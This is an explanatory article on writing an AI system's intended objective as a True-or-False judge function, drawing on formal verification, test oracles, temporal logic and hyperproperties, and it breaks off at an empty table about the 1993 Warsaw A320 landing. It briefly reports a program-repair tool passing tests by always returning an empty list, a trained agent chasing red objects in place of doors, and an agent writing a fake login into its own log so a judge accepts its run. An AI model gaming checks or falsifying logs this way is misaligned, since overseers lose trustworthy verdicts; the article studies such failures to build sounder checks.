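# Writing an intended objective as a True-or-False judge function for an AI system

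## What a judge function is

A judge function is a program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns True if the output is what the designers intended and False if it is not. Judge functions are part of the study of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The intended objective is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A judge function is an attempt to write that objective down precisely enough for a computer to apply it to each case without human help.

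The term "judge function" comes from Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a theoretical paper about what can and cannot be proved about AI systems. For that purpose they take the judge function as given, but anyone who wants to use one has to write it first.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that nobody can observe an intention directly and that people easily reconstruct one after the event. If nobody fixed the intention beforehand, almost any harmful result can later pass for an unintended one. Writing the judge before the system runs prevents this. The judge may still be wrong, but because it is on record, people can discover the error.

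### The definition and its two conditions

Melo and colleagues treat the AI system as an ordinary program M that turns a string of bytes i into a string of bytes o, so that M(i) = o. The judge J_v is another program, which takes both strings and returns True or False. The subscript v stands for the values and preferences that the judge encodes. Designers with different values would write a different judge, but the notation J(i, o) is enough when the values are not at issue. The bytes can represent anything. For a robot, i may hold sensor readings and o the commands to its actuators, such as motors and valves. For a language model, both are text. Some formulations also give the judge context beyond the input and output.

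Take a system whose whole job is to sort lists of numbers. Its judge makes two checks. It goes along the output and compares each number with the next, and returns False if a larger one ever comes before a smaller one. Then it counts how often each number occurs in the input and in the output, and returns False if the counts differ. An output that survives both checks gets True. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] the verdicts run like this:

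| Output | In order? | Same items as the input? | J(i, o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 3, 4, 5] | yes | yes | True |
| [1, 1, 3, 5, 4] | no | yes | False |
| [1, 3, 4, 5] | yes | no, a 1 is missing | False |
| [ ] | yes | no, everything is missing | False |

*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of *Software Foundations*, an online textbook on machine-checked proof, sets the same requirement for a whole sorting program. For every input list, the output must be a sorted permutation (rearrangement) of the input.

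Without the count, an empty list passes, because it has no neighbours out of order. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, reports that this happened when MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty programs. GenProg scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. The evaluators gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that measured only whether the output was in order, and it produced a program that always returned an empty list.

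The tests' error is called a false acceptance, which means that the judge returns True for a case that the intended objective excludes. A false rejection is the opposite error, where the judge returns False for a case that the intended objective allows. For example, a sorting judge that required each number to be strictly larger than the one before it would falsely reject [1, 1, 3, 4, 5].

Melo and colleagues require the judge function J to reject at least one input-output pair and to accept at least one output for each input.

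A system satisfies a judge function J if J accepts its output on every input. If J accepts every possible output, a system satisfies J exactly when it finishes computing on every input, whatever it outputs.

If some input had no acceptable output, no system could satisfy J, and there would be nothing to replace a rejected output with for that input. This mistake is easy to make because rules that are sensible alone can conflict. For example, a designer might add a rule against repeated numbers to the sorting judge, perhaps because repeats usually point to a data-entry mistake. Then [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] has no acceptable output, because the count requires two 1s and the new rule forbids them. A designer can show that J rejects something by giving one rejected pair, but showing that J accepts some output for every input takes a general argument, because there are infinitely many inputs.

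The two conditions ensure that some possible systems satisfy J and others do not. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) puts this in the usual terms of computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can do. An alignment property is a set of functions that programs compute, and it is non-trivial if at least one such function is in the set and at least one is outside it. Melo and colleagues' conditions on J guarantee both. A program that tries outputs in turn until J accepts one computes a function in the set, and its search always ends because an acceptable output exists and J always answers. A program that gives a rejected output on any input computes a function outside the set, because a single violation is enough to fail. A judge can meet both conditions and still be a bad one, such as a "sorting judge" that accepts only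 the empty list for every input.

### Why the judge has to halt

That search works only because J returns an answer for every pair. Some programs run forever, and a judge that did so would give no verdict.

A yes-or-no question is decidable if some program halts with the right answer for every instance of it. Whether one list is a sorted rearrangement of another is decidable, because both lists are finite and a program can finish checking the order and the items. The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, which is called the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program answers this correctly in all cases. Suppose a program H did. We could then build a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program would halt when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H returns yes and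 stopping if H returns no. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D, and no such H exists.

We can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops. If it never stops, we wait forever without learning that the answer is no. A question like this is confirmable, or "semi-decidable" in textbooks, which means that some program eventually outputs yes for every true instance and never for a false one, but may run forever on false ones. The lecture notes *Computability theory* give the halting set as the crucial example and show that it is built on a decidable question, whether the program halts within t steps. We can decide this for any given t by running the program for t steps and checking whether it has stopped. The halting problem is whether the program halts within t steps for some t.

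The sorting system is a more relevant example. Suppose a sorting program is certain to halt on every list. Whether it gets some list wrong is confirmable, because we can run it on the lists one by one and check each result with J. The first False confirms that it does. If the program is correct on every list, the search never ends, and no number of Trues establishes that it will sort the next list correctly.

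A condition that is merely confirmable cannot serve as a judge as it stands. Suppose the designers of a program-writing system want every program it writes to finish eventually. A judge that ran each program to find out would hang on any that never finished. The usual solution is to add a time limit, such as checking whether the program finishes within an hour. This condition is decidable, but it differs from the intended one, because every program that finishes after more than an hour is now a false rejection. The designers may be happy with that, but they should know that they have changed the objective.

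The system has to halt too, since J cannot evaluate an output that never arrives. Melo and colleagues propose that the judge should impose a halting constraint on the system. They note that deployed language models already have a crude one, because the surrounding software stops generation after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls such a model in an open-ended loop is not guaranteed to halt.

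### Outer alignment, inner alignment and proof

GenProg's empty-list program passed all its tests, so the fault was in the tests. This is a failure of outer alignment, which concerns whether the judge function J matches the intended objective. Inner alignment, as Melo and colleagues use the term, is whether the system satisfies J, and it can fail even when J is faultless.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. An agent is rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door happens to be red. It then enters mazes where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors. The agent may still go to the door, or it may reliably go to the red objects, because "reach a door" and "reach something red" earned the same reward throughout training. An agent that goes to the red objects fails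 the judge function, which correctly expressed the intended objective from the start.

Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment more narrowly. Their definition applies to trained systems that search for outputs that score well on some internal goal, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that goal and the criterion that training used to select the system. Whether a system contains such a search depends on its internal structure, which is not an input to J. In mazes where the doors are the only red things, the agent that pursues red things and the agent that pursues doors get the same verdicts. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) also gives a looser definition, whether an AI system robustly fulfils the objective it has been given, and this is the one that fits a judge of inputs and outputs.

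A system may satisfy J without anyone being able to prove it, just as a sorting program may be correct on every list without anyone having shown it. Software Foundations sets the proof for insertion sort as an exercise. The reader shows that inserting a number into a sorted list leaves it sorted, then builds up to lists of any length. The wording of the specification affects how hard the proof is. "Sorted" can mean that each number is no larger than its neighbour to the right, or that for any two positions, the number at the earlier one is no larger than the number at the later one. These definitions are equivalent, yet the textbook rates the insertion step at three stars with the first and five with the second.

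Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Großmann's central argument is that a well-defined target guarantees neither that a system will meet it nor that anyone can verify that it does. He accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions, and sorting is a very narrow objective. The ease of the sorting example is therefore not evidence about judges for conversation or driving.

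Melo and colleagues assume that outer alignment is solved. That is a fair assumption for a theorem, which is stronger if it holds even with a perfect judge. They acknowledge that defining J is "the main difficulty" in a practical application. No proof can relate J to a wish that nobody has formalised. A proof can only relate J to another formal statement, as when Software Foundations asks its reader to prove two definitions of "sorted" equivalent, which does catch slips in either definition.

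Even for sorting, a judge function can fail to capture the intended objective. Suppose the system sorts staff records by age, and two people are both 40. A judge that checks only order and contents will accept those two records in either order. If the designers wanted ties to keep their original order, they needed a *stable* sort. *What is a sorting function* treats stable sorting as a separate notion and gives a characterisation of it that can be used to monitor a sorter's inputs and outputs as it runs. A judge can therefore check for stability fairly easily, but someone first has to notice that the instruction "sort these" doesn't specify how to order ties.

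### The test oracle

Software engineers have worked on judges for decades, calling them test oracles. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in a program under test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to William Howden in 1978. It defines an oracle as a partial function from a sequence of test activities (things done to the program and things observed about it) to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle may have no answer for some sequences. The paper also defines a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1, for cases where a plain verdict would take too many resources or where some imprecision is tolerable.

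Barr and colleagues assess oracles against a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle G that is always right. An oracle is sound if it accepts only what G accepts, and complete if it accepts everything G accepts. For a judge function, soundness means no false acceptances and completeness means no false rejections. They add that G is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases, and that oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete.

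Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, make the same distinction between what people want and what they have written. Their "specification" means the true requirements of the software rather than the possibly flawed written version, so it corresponds to the intended objective. They say that most real oracles aim at completeness, though an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ will reject an adequate 1.3334. Few are sound, because an oracle commonly observes only some of a program's outputs and misses faults in the others. They also found that an older formal definition, by Gourlay, allows an oracle that returns true for everything. Melo and colleagues' requirement that J reject something rules out that oracle but few others.

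Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle's knowledge comes from. In 317 of them, it comes from a formal specification, as with the sorting judge. Another 245 derive the oracle from something else, such as an earlier version of the program or a relation that must hold between several runs. For example, shuffling a list of numbers must not change the sorted result. A further 76 cover implicit oracles, which rely on general knowledge, such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. The remaining 56 deal with cases where there is no automatic oracle, so a person judges the output using informal expectations, norms and domain knowledge that nobody has put into a specification. Barr and colleagues describe human judgment as a last resort that is very common in industry.

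A judge function cannot consult a person while it is deciding a case. J is a program, so it must already contain whatever the person would have known. It must also answer every time. A tester can skip tests for which the oracle has no answer, but a judge attached to a working system has to handle whatever the system's users and surroundings send. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard to copy. Barr and colleagues allow that one could regard human oracles as correct by definition, which makes correctness subjective. But they also report a study in which people misclassified half of the incorrect guesses that a tool made about the rules a program obeys.

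### Blocking, training and proving

Designers can use a judge J in three ways. They can block outputs by checking each one with J and, when J rejects it, returning another that J accepts; Melo and colleagues call this masking. They can train a system, using J's verdicts to choose which behaviour to reinforce. They can also try to prove that the system satisfies J on every input, though Melo and colleagues show that no single program can determine this for every possible system.

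The same judge may suit one use and not another. If J is used to block outputs, it must run on every output while somebody waits, and an acceptable replacement must be available. This is awkward for sorting numbers, because J accepts only the correct answer, so the safeguard would have to contain a working sorter. In training, candidates survive because J accepts them, so if J has a gap, the process can produce a wrong output that J accepts, such as GenProg's empty list. In a proof, J may never run, so its form matters more than its speed, as with the two definitions of "sorted".

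## Choosing what the judge is shown

A judge returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same data. If two cases give it identical data and the designers want only one of them accepted, the judge will be wrong about one of them, however carefully they write it. The designers therefore need to decide what the judge receives before they write its rules. A judge that receives only the data listed in one row of this table cannot check the requirement in the next row.

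| What the judge receives | A requirement it can check |
|---|---|
| The output | A probability lies between 0 and 1 |
| The input and the output | The output is the input in sorted order |
| The input, the output and some context | The payment does not exceed the balance |
| A whole run | The system logs in before reading data |
| Several runs together | The report does not depend on the secret |

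### One output at a time

If a weather system outputs a probability of rain, a judge J(o) can check that the number lies between 0 and 1 without any weather data. It will reject 1.7, but it will accept 0.9 on a day when the right answer was 0.2.

To judge a sorting program, the judge needs to see the input as well as the output. The list [1, 2, 3] is right for the input [3, 1, 2] and wrong for [5, 4]. A judge that receives only the output can check only whether the list is in order, as GenProg's tests did.

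Suppose a customer asks an assistant to pay a £100 bill, and the assistant issues a transfer of £100. The input and output are the same whether the account holds £150 or £50, but the designers want the judge to accept the payment only if the account holds £150. The judge therefore needs the balance as well, so the function becomes J(i, o, c), where i is the input, o is the output and c is the context. Context can be anything relevant that is in neither the input nor the output, such as today's date or the user's permissions. The designers could add the balance to the input instead, but they may not want the assistant to receive it.

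### Rules about a whole run

Suppose the assistant must log in before reading data, and it has just read a customer's file. The request and the file may be identical whether or not it logged in ten steps earlier, so the judge needs the run, which is the ordered record of the system's inputs and outputs. Designers can instead put a "logged in" flag in the context, but then another component has to watch the run and set the flag.

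*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines two kinds of rule about runs. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states, with a finished run repeating its last state forever. A property P is a set of such runs.

- P is a safety property if every violation shows in a finite part of the run. For every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that the first i states of σ, followed by any continuation β, give a run outside P.
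- P is a liveness property if no finite part of a run can violate it. For every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

"Log in before reading data" is a safety property, because nothing the system does later can undo a read that came too early. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because an answer may still come however long the customer has waited. Adding a deadline of, say, one minute turns it into a safety property, since any violation can be seen when the minute is up. The deadline also changes the objective, as does the time limit on programs that might never halt.

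Many rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one of each. To see why, take any property P and let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can each be continued to some run in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every run except those that are in S but not in P. A run is then in both S and L exactly when it is in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning can be continued to a run in P, that run is also in L. If it can't, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. Any rule about runs can thus be split into a safety part, whose violations a judge can catch as they happen, and a liveness part, whose violations can't be detected at any finite point.

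### Two rules in linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a notation for rules about runs. Its formulas start from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "login" (the system logs in at this step), and combine them with operators that can refer to later steps. These are the operators needed here, with the meanings that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) give in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*:

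| Formula | Reading | True at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not p | p is false at that step |
| p ∨ q | p or q | at least one of them is true at that step |
| p → q | if p, then q | p is false or q is true at that step |
| F p | eventually p | p is true at that step or a later one |
| G p | always p | p is true at that step and every later one |
| p U q | p until q | q is true at that step or a later one, and p is true at every step before that |

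A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first step. The log-in rule and the rule about answering requests become:

¬read U login

G(request → F answer)

The first formula means that the system does not read until it logs in, and the second means that whenever a request arrives, an answer comes at that step or later. The first is stricter than the English sentence, because "until" is true only if the login eventually happens. A system that never logs in and never reads anything therefore violates the first formula. The designers can remove this false rejection by allowing that case explicitly: (¬read U login) ∨ G ¬read.

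Alpern and Schneider use "until" as their example of a property that is neither safety nor liveness. Here the safety part is "no reading before login" and the liveness part is "login eventually happens". The corrected formula keeps only the safety part. Related logics apply the same operators to real-valued signals, such as a robot's sensor readings.

### The verdict "not yet settled"

LTL formulas are about infinite runs, but a judge attached to a working system receives a run that is still going on. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts. The verdict is False if no continuation of the run could satisfy the rule, and True if every continuation would. Otherwise it is inconclusive, or "not yet settled". For the corrected log-in rule and the rule about requests, this gives:

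| Steps so far | Log in before reading | Every request eventually gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | not yet settled | not yet settled |
| read | False | not yet settled |
| login | True | not yet settled |
| login, request | True | not yet settled |
| login, request, answer | True | not yet settled |

A judge that can only return True or False would have to return one of them even when nothing has happened yet. True would be misleading because the next step may break the rule, and False would reject a system that has done nothing wrong.

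The right-hand column cannot be settled while the run continues, because the system might answer every outstanding request or ignore the next one forever. A rule such as "never email customer data to an outside address" can be settled only as False during the run, because even after a clean record, the next step could break it. Reading the program's code does not remove the difficulty in general, as Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

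A judge function returns only True or False, so its designers must choose which yes-or-no question it answers about an unfinished run. One option is "Has the system already broken the rule beyond repair?" This suits a safeguard that checks each action before it happens, but a long series of "no" answers does not show that the whole run will comply. For a finished run, Alpern and Schneider's convention of treating the last state as repeating forever lets the judge give a definite answer. A request still waiting at the end is then never answered, so it counts as a violation.

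Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that translates any LTL formula into a monitor, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The monitor reads the run one step at a time, without rereading earlier steps, and outputs one of the three verdicts after each step. The log-in rule needs three states: neither event has happened, the login came first, or the read came first. The monitor gives a final verdict as soon as the steps so far settle whether the run satisfies the formula.

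### Several runs together

Suppose a system holds a secret, which is either 0 or 1, and publishes a one-digit report. The rule is that the report must not depend on the secret. Here are three possible systems:

| System | Report if the secret is 0 | Report if the secret is 1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always publishes 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Always publishes 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Publishes the secret | 0 | 1 | no |

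The system that publishes the secret has two possible runs. In the first, the secret is 0 and the system publishes 0. A system that always publishes 0 leaks nothing but can produce the same run, so a judge that sees only single runs must accept this run or wrongly reject a good system. In the second, the secret is 1 and the system publishes 1. The judge must accept this run too, because a system that always publishes 1 can also produce it. The judge therefore accepts both runs of a system that leaks the secret, since the leak shows only when the runs are compared.

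*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. It represents a system by the set of all its runs. An ordinary property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of runs is one of them. If we write each run as (secret, report), the secrecy rule includes the sets {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (1, 1)} but not {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. Researchers studied particular hyperproperties long before the term existed. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) traces one of them, noninterference, to 1982. Noninterference requires that a privileged user's actions have no effect on what an unprivileged user observes.

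*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" (∀) and "for some run" (∃) to LTL. Ho, Zhou and Jones (2019) give this example:

∀πₐ ∀π_b G(Iₐ = I_b) ⇒ G(Oₐ = O_b)

For any two runs a and b, if the inputs I always agree, then the outputs O always agree. We get the secrecy rule by letting I stand for only the public inputs, so the secret can differ between the two runs.

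Clarkson and Schneider extend safety and liveness to sets of runs. Every violation of a hypersafety property shows in a finite number of finite runs. Two runs are enough to expose the system that publishes its secret, but other rules need more. Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and publishes one share per run. It takes k runs to show that the system has broken a rule against publishing all k shares. Clarkson and Schneider prove that, when a fixed number k of runs is always enough to show a violation, one can replace the hyperproperty with an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system run side by side. A judge can therefore treat k runs as one larger case.

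Secrecy is harder to judge when the reports are unfinished. If one report reads "profits rose" and the other "profits rose sharply", the first may be complete or still being written. Pérez-Acle requires the complete reports to match, and under that definition a judge cannot in general confirm either a leak or its absence. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a definition that ignores the difference if one report only stops earlier than the other. Two finite runs are then enough to show any violation, but the definition allows a system to reveal its secret by stopping early when the secret is 1.

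A language model that samples its words may write two different reports from the same secret, so a judge that required identical reports would falsely reject it. Clarkson and Schneider also describe a probabilistic version of the rule, which here would require each possible report to be as likely with one secret as with any other. Two differing reports cannot show a violation of that version, so a judge would need to estimate the probabilities from many runs.

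Removing some of a system's runs cannot break a single-run rule that every run satisfies, but it can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may publish 0, 1 or its secret bit, so either output is possible whatever the secret is. If we restrict the system to publishing its secret bit, every remaining run was already possible, but the output now reveals the secret. A safeguard that blocks outputs also removes runs, so it could introduce a leak in the same way.

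Equal error rates across groups are another requirement on many runs taken together. Suppose a loan system wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 10% in another. Any one of those refusals could also have come from a system with equal rates, so a judge of single decisions cannot tell the two systems apart. If one run contains a whole month's decisions, a judge can compare the rates within that run, but requiring equal rates in each run is different from requiring them over all runs. Clarkson and Schneider make the same distinction for response times. A system whose mean response time over all its runs is under one second may still have some runs that are far slower.

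### Temporal logic and rewards

Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn from numerical scores, usually state the objective as a reward for each step, a number that depends only on the state before the step, the action and the state after it. The agent learns to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, with each step's reward weighted less than the previous one's by a constant factor γ, the discount.

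*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective, including rewards per step and linear temporal logic (LTL). It treats an objective as a ranking of policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. One formalism can express another if it can produce every ranking that the other can, in every environment. For each of the 289 ordered pairs of formalisms, the paper determines whether the first can express the second. Here, an LTL formula ranks policies by the probability that a run satisfies it.

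Linear temporal logic (LTL) can provably express a ranking that per-step rewards cannot. For example, suppose an agent in an environment with only one state presses a button with probability ε at each step, and the rule is G ¬press ("never press"). If ε is 0, the agent satisfies the rule with probability 1. For any ε above 0, the agent is certain to press eventually in an infinite run, so the probability is 0. LTL therefore puts the agent with ε = 0 first and ranks all the others equally.

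A reward of r₀ for not pressing and r₁ for pressing gives an expected total of ((1 − ε)r₀ + εr₁)/(1 − γ), which is a straight line in ε. If the total is the same for every ε above 0, it has that same value at ε = 0, so no choice of r₀ and r₁ gives the LTL ranking. In general, a small change in the policy changes the expected reward only slightly but can make the probability of satisfying an LTL formula jump. Subramani and colleagues show that reward machines, which let the reward depend on a finite memory of what has happened, have the same limitation.

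Rewards can also express rankings that LTL cannot. Suppose a delivery robot can take a route of 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and each route always produces the same run. An LTL formula is either true or false of a run, so at least two routes must tie. A reward of −1 per minute ranks all three.

Neither ranking is always better. "Never press" ranks an agent that presses once a century equal to one that presses every second, which most designers would not want. Subramani and colleagues found that every formalism is unable to express some rankings, except the one in which designers rank policies directly. They suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general. They considered only policies that depend on the current state and did not study how training difficulty varies between formalisms.

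In practice, people combine the two. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the usual way to train an agent on an LTL objective. Designers translate the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the formula, and attach rewards to combinations of the automaton's state and the environment's state. This is compatible with the proof about reward machines because the aim is to find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, which does not require the rewards to rank all the other policies correctly.

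### What a True-or-False verdict loses

The delivery routes tied because a True-or-False verdict doesn't record how long each delivery took. A judge that accepts deliveries within 10 minutes returns True for both 5 and 10 minutes, and False for both 11 minutes and 3 hours. Designers can keep the delivery time by recording it alongside the verdict.

A True-or-False judge also makes it hard to allow trade-offs. Suppose the robot must arrive within 10 minutes and use less than 20% of its battery. A judge that requires both will reject a delivery that takes 10 minutes and 5 seconds and uses hardly any power, even if the designers would accept it. They can write an exception, but they have to decide in advance how much extra time to allow for a given saving in battery. Replacing the verdict with a numerical score does not always solve the problem. Some rankings compare policies on one measure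 and use another only to break ties, as in "safety first, then speed". Subramani and colleagues point out that no real-valued score can represent certain rankings of this kind.

A judge that receives only one run at a time cannot correctly enforce a limit on how often failures occur. If the rule is "at most one failure in a million runs", no single run can violate it. The judge could reject every failure, but that would be stricter than the rule, and accepting every failure would impose no limit.

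If the limit applies to the long-run average, even a large batch of runs may not show whether the system meets it. After 3 failures in the first 1,000 runs, another 2,999,000 runs without a failure would bring the rate down to exactly one in a million. Clarkson and Schneider make the same argument about mean response time. Enough fast responses could follow any finite record of slow ones to produce a good average, so the requirement is a liveness condition on sets of runs. Designers can get a definite answer by fixing the batch size, for example by allowing at most one failure in each successive million runs. The judge then receives the record of a million runs and returns False if it contains more than one failure.

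Scoring each run and averaging the scores does not express a threshold on how often something happens. Subramani and colleagues consider the objective of making a particular run happen with probability at least one half, with no preference between probabilities above that. Encouraging that run requires scoring it higher than the alternatives, but then the average keeps rising as the run becomes more likely, even past one half. The threshold has to apply to the frequency itself, measured over many runs.

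### What more context costs

More context lets a judge express more requirements, but somebody has to supply it. The judge's input must be finite because the judge has to halt. The monitor for the log-in rule needs only three states however long the run becomes, but a judge for "never pay the same invoice twice" has to remember every invoice number it has seen, so its records keep growing. If the designers keep only the last year's numbers, the judge will wrongly accept a duplicate of an older invoice.

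The context also has to be available when the judge decides. Comparing wrongful refusals across groups requires knowing which refused applicants would have repaid, and a lender usually doesn't find out because it never lent them the money. Checking the secrecy rule requires a second run with a different secret, but a system in use has only the secret it was given. Its operators can produce the second run in a test, before deployment or on a separate copy, but must then assume the tested system behaves like the one in use.

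Finally, the context has to be correct. Suppose an account holds £100 and two requests to pay out £80 arrive at the same moment. If the judge checks each against the balance of £100, it accepts both and the account is overdrawn. To prevent this, the bank has to reserve the money for one payment before the judge checks the other.

The system being judged may also be able to change the context. If an agent writes its own activity log, it can record a login that never happened, and a judge that relies on the log will accept the run. Clarkson and Schneider's formal rule for access control avoids a similar problem by checking each operation against the permissions in force just before it. If the rule used the permissions in force afterwards, an operation that granted itself permission would pass.

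## Judging sensor readings and actuator commands

The designers of a physical system want a result in the world, such as a reactor shutting down when its pressure is too high or a car not running into the one in front. The judge receives only the sensor readings, i, and the commands that the system sends to its actuators, o. It must decide from these whether the designers would be satisfied with the result, without direct access to the pressure or the other car.

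### The four-variable model

Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, set out a model that keeps the world and the numbers apart. It has four kinds of variable:

- monitored quantities m, which the users want the system to measure, such as the pressure in a reactor
- inputs i, the values in the computer's input registers
- outputs o, the values in its output registers
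- controlled quantities c, which the system is meant to control, such as whether the reactor is running

Five relations connect them. A relation here is a set of pairs:

| Relation | Pairs | A pair belongs to it if |
|---|---|---|
| NAT | (m, c) | nature and existing equipment allow c to occur with m |
| REQ | (m, c) | a correctly working system may produce c when the world is at m |
| IN | (m, i) | the sensors can give the reading i when the world is at m |
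| SOF | (i, o) | the software can output o on the reading i |
| OUT | (o, c) | the actuators can produce c when the software outputs o |

One value of m can correspond to several readings because sensors are imprecise. REQ usually permits several values of c because small errors are tolerable. Each variable can also stand for a history, such as the pressure at every moment of a day.

REQ is as much of the intended objective as anyone has written down. SOF is the system the judge evaluates. The judge J(i, o) receives only the two middle variables, so its designers have to work out what REQ implies for those variables. Parnas and Madey advise writing the requirements about the quantities users care about, even if the system will have to measure something else. For a judge, this means writing REQ before J, because designers who start from the available sensors may never write down what they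 wanted the readings for.

Parnas and Madey call the software acceptable if, for all m, i, o and c (∧ means "and"):

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

Each state of the world can produce certain readings, the software can give certain outputs on each reading, and each output can have certain effects. The requirements must permit every one of those effects that is physically possible.

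### Software that passes by doing nothing

Software that never outputs anything satisfies this condition, because no chain from m ever reaches c. Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum (2015), in *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model*, object that the condition is too weak for safety-critical systems. They call it "angelic" because it works only if designers and software happen to make the right choice wherever they could make a wrong one.

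The condition also holds for software that works only some of the time. In one example, a converter turns a voltage into a whole number, and the software must output twice that number. The software stores its result in 8 bits, which can hold at most 255. At 2.49 volts, a perfect converter gives 127, which doubles to 254. The real converter has an error of up to 0.02 volts, so it may give 126, 127 or 128. Twice 128 is 256, which is too large, so the software crashes or returns a wrong number. The model treats this as a chain with no result, and the condition still holds because the other two chains end correctly.

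The condition can also pass a design that attempts an impossible effect, because it doesn't check anything that NAT excludes. Suppose an autopilot's requirements permit a climb steeper than the aircraft can manage. NAT excludes this climb, so a design that attempts it passes.

Patcas and colleagues replace the condition with a "demonic" one, which assumes that anything that can go wrong will. The software must now respond to every reading that can arise, and every possible effect of its response must be permitted. From this they derive the least restrictive specification that acceptable software can have. It is a set of pairs (i, o), so it can serve as a judge:

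J(i, o) = True if and only if REQ(m, c) holds for every m with IN(m, i) and every c with OUT(o, c)

They add that i must be a reading that some relevant state can produce and that o must have some effect. Without the first requirement, the judge would accept every command when a broken sensor gives an impossible reading, because no state fits the reading and "for every m" has nothing to check. Parnas and Madey acknowledge that their condition has the same flaw, since it accepts any software behaviour when a device is broken. They suggest writing separate "fail-soft" requirements for such cases, with weaker assumptions about the devices and weaker demands on the system.

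### One reading, two states

Suppose two states of the world, m₁ and m₂, can both produce the reading i, and the command o is right in m₁ but wrong in m₂. The judge receives the same i and o in both states, so it returns the same verdict and must be wrong in one of them. True is a false acceptance in m₂, and False is a false rejection in m₁.

The demonic judge can still accept another command if that command is right in both states. If no command is right in both, the judge rejects every command for that reading, which violates Melo and colleagues' condition that J accept at least one output for each input. Patcas and colleagues prove that acceptable software exists exactly when every relevant state produces some reading and every such reading has at least one output that the judge accepts.

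Their main example, a pressure monitor in a nuclear shutdown system, fails this test. The requirements are:

| Pressure | Required output |
|---|---|
| 2400 or less | do not trip (no shutdown) |
| between 2400 and 2450 | keep the previous output |
| 2450 or more | trip (start the shutdown) |

The middle band prevents the output from flickering when the pressure hovers around one value. The sensor's converter drops the fraction and can then be wrong by up to 5 units either way, so a reading of 2395 can come from any pressure from 2390 up to, but not including, 2401. If the previous output was "trip", the monitor must cancel it at a pressure of 2399 and keep it at 2400.5. Both pressures can give a reading of 2395, so neither output is always right for that reading. The same problem affects all readings from 2395 to 2405 if the previous output was "trip", and from 2445 to 2454 if it was not.

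The designers could buy a better sensor, but any sensor with some error leaves a few such readings near the limits. Patcas and colleagues instead relax the requirements just enough to make them achievable. In the version they work out, the monitor may trip or wait at pressures from 2450 up to 2460. The software can then trip at readings of 2455 or more.

This makes the judge consistent by changing the objective, since the original requirement did not allow the reactor to run at 2455. Another of their options puts the tolerance below the limit, at pressures from 2440 to 2450. The software then has to trip at a reading of 2445, which causes some unnecessary shutdowns but never leaves the reactor running above 2450. Mathematically, the two options are equally small changes. Patcas and colleagues say the client and domain experts would need to approve whichever option the engineers choose.

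### "On the ground" at Warsaw

Airliners slow down after landing with the help of spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift, and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Both are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the aircraft needs a rule that allows them only on the ground. No sensor on the Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 measured "on the ground" directly. The official accident report, in a transcription by the University of Bielefeld (1996), gives the conditions that stood in for it:

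| Device | Condition |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | the shock-absorbing struts of both main landing gears are compressed, with a load of at least 6,300 kg each, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | the struts of both main landing gears are compressed |

The crew expected windshear and a crosswind, so they came in fast and banked to the right. The right gear touched the wet runway first, and the left followed 9 seconds later:

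| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
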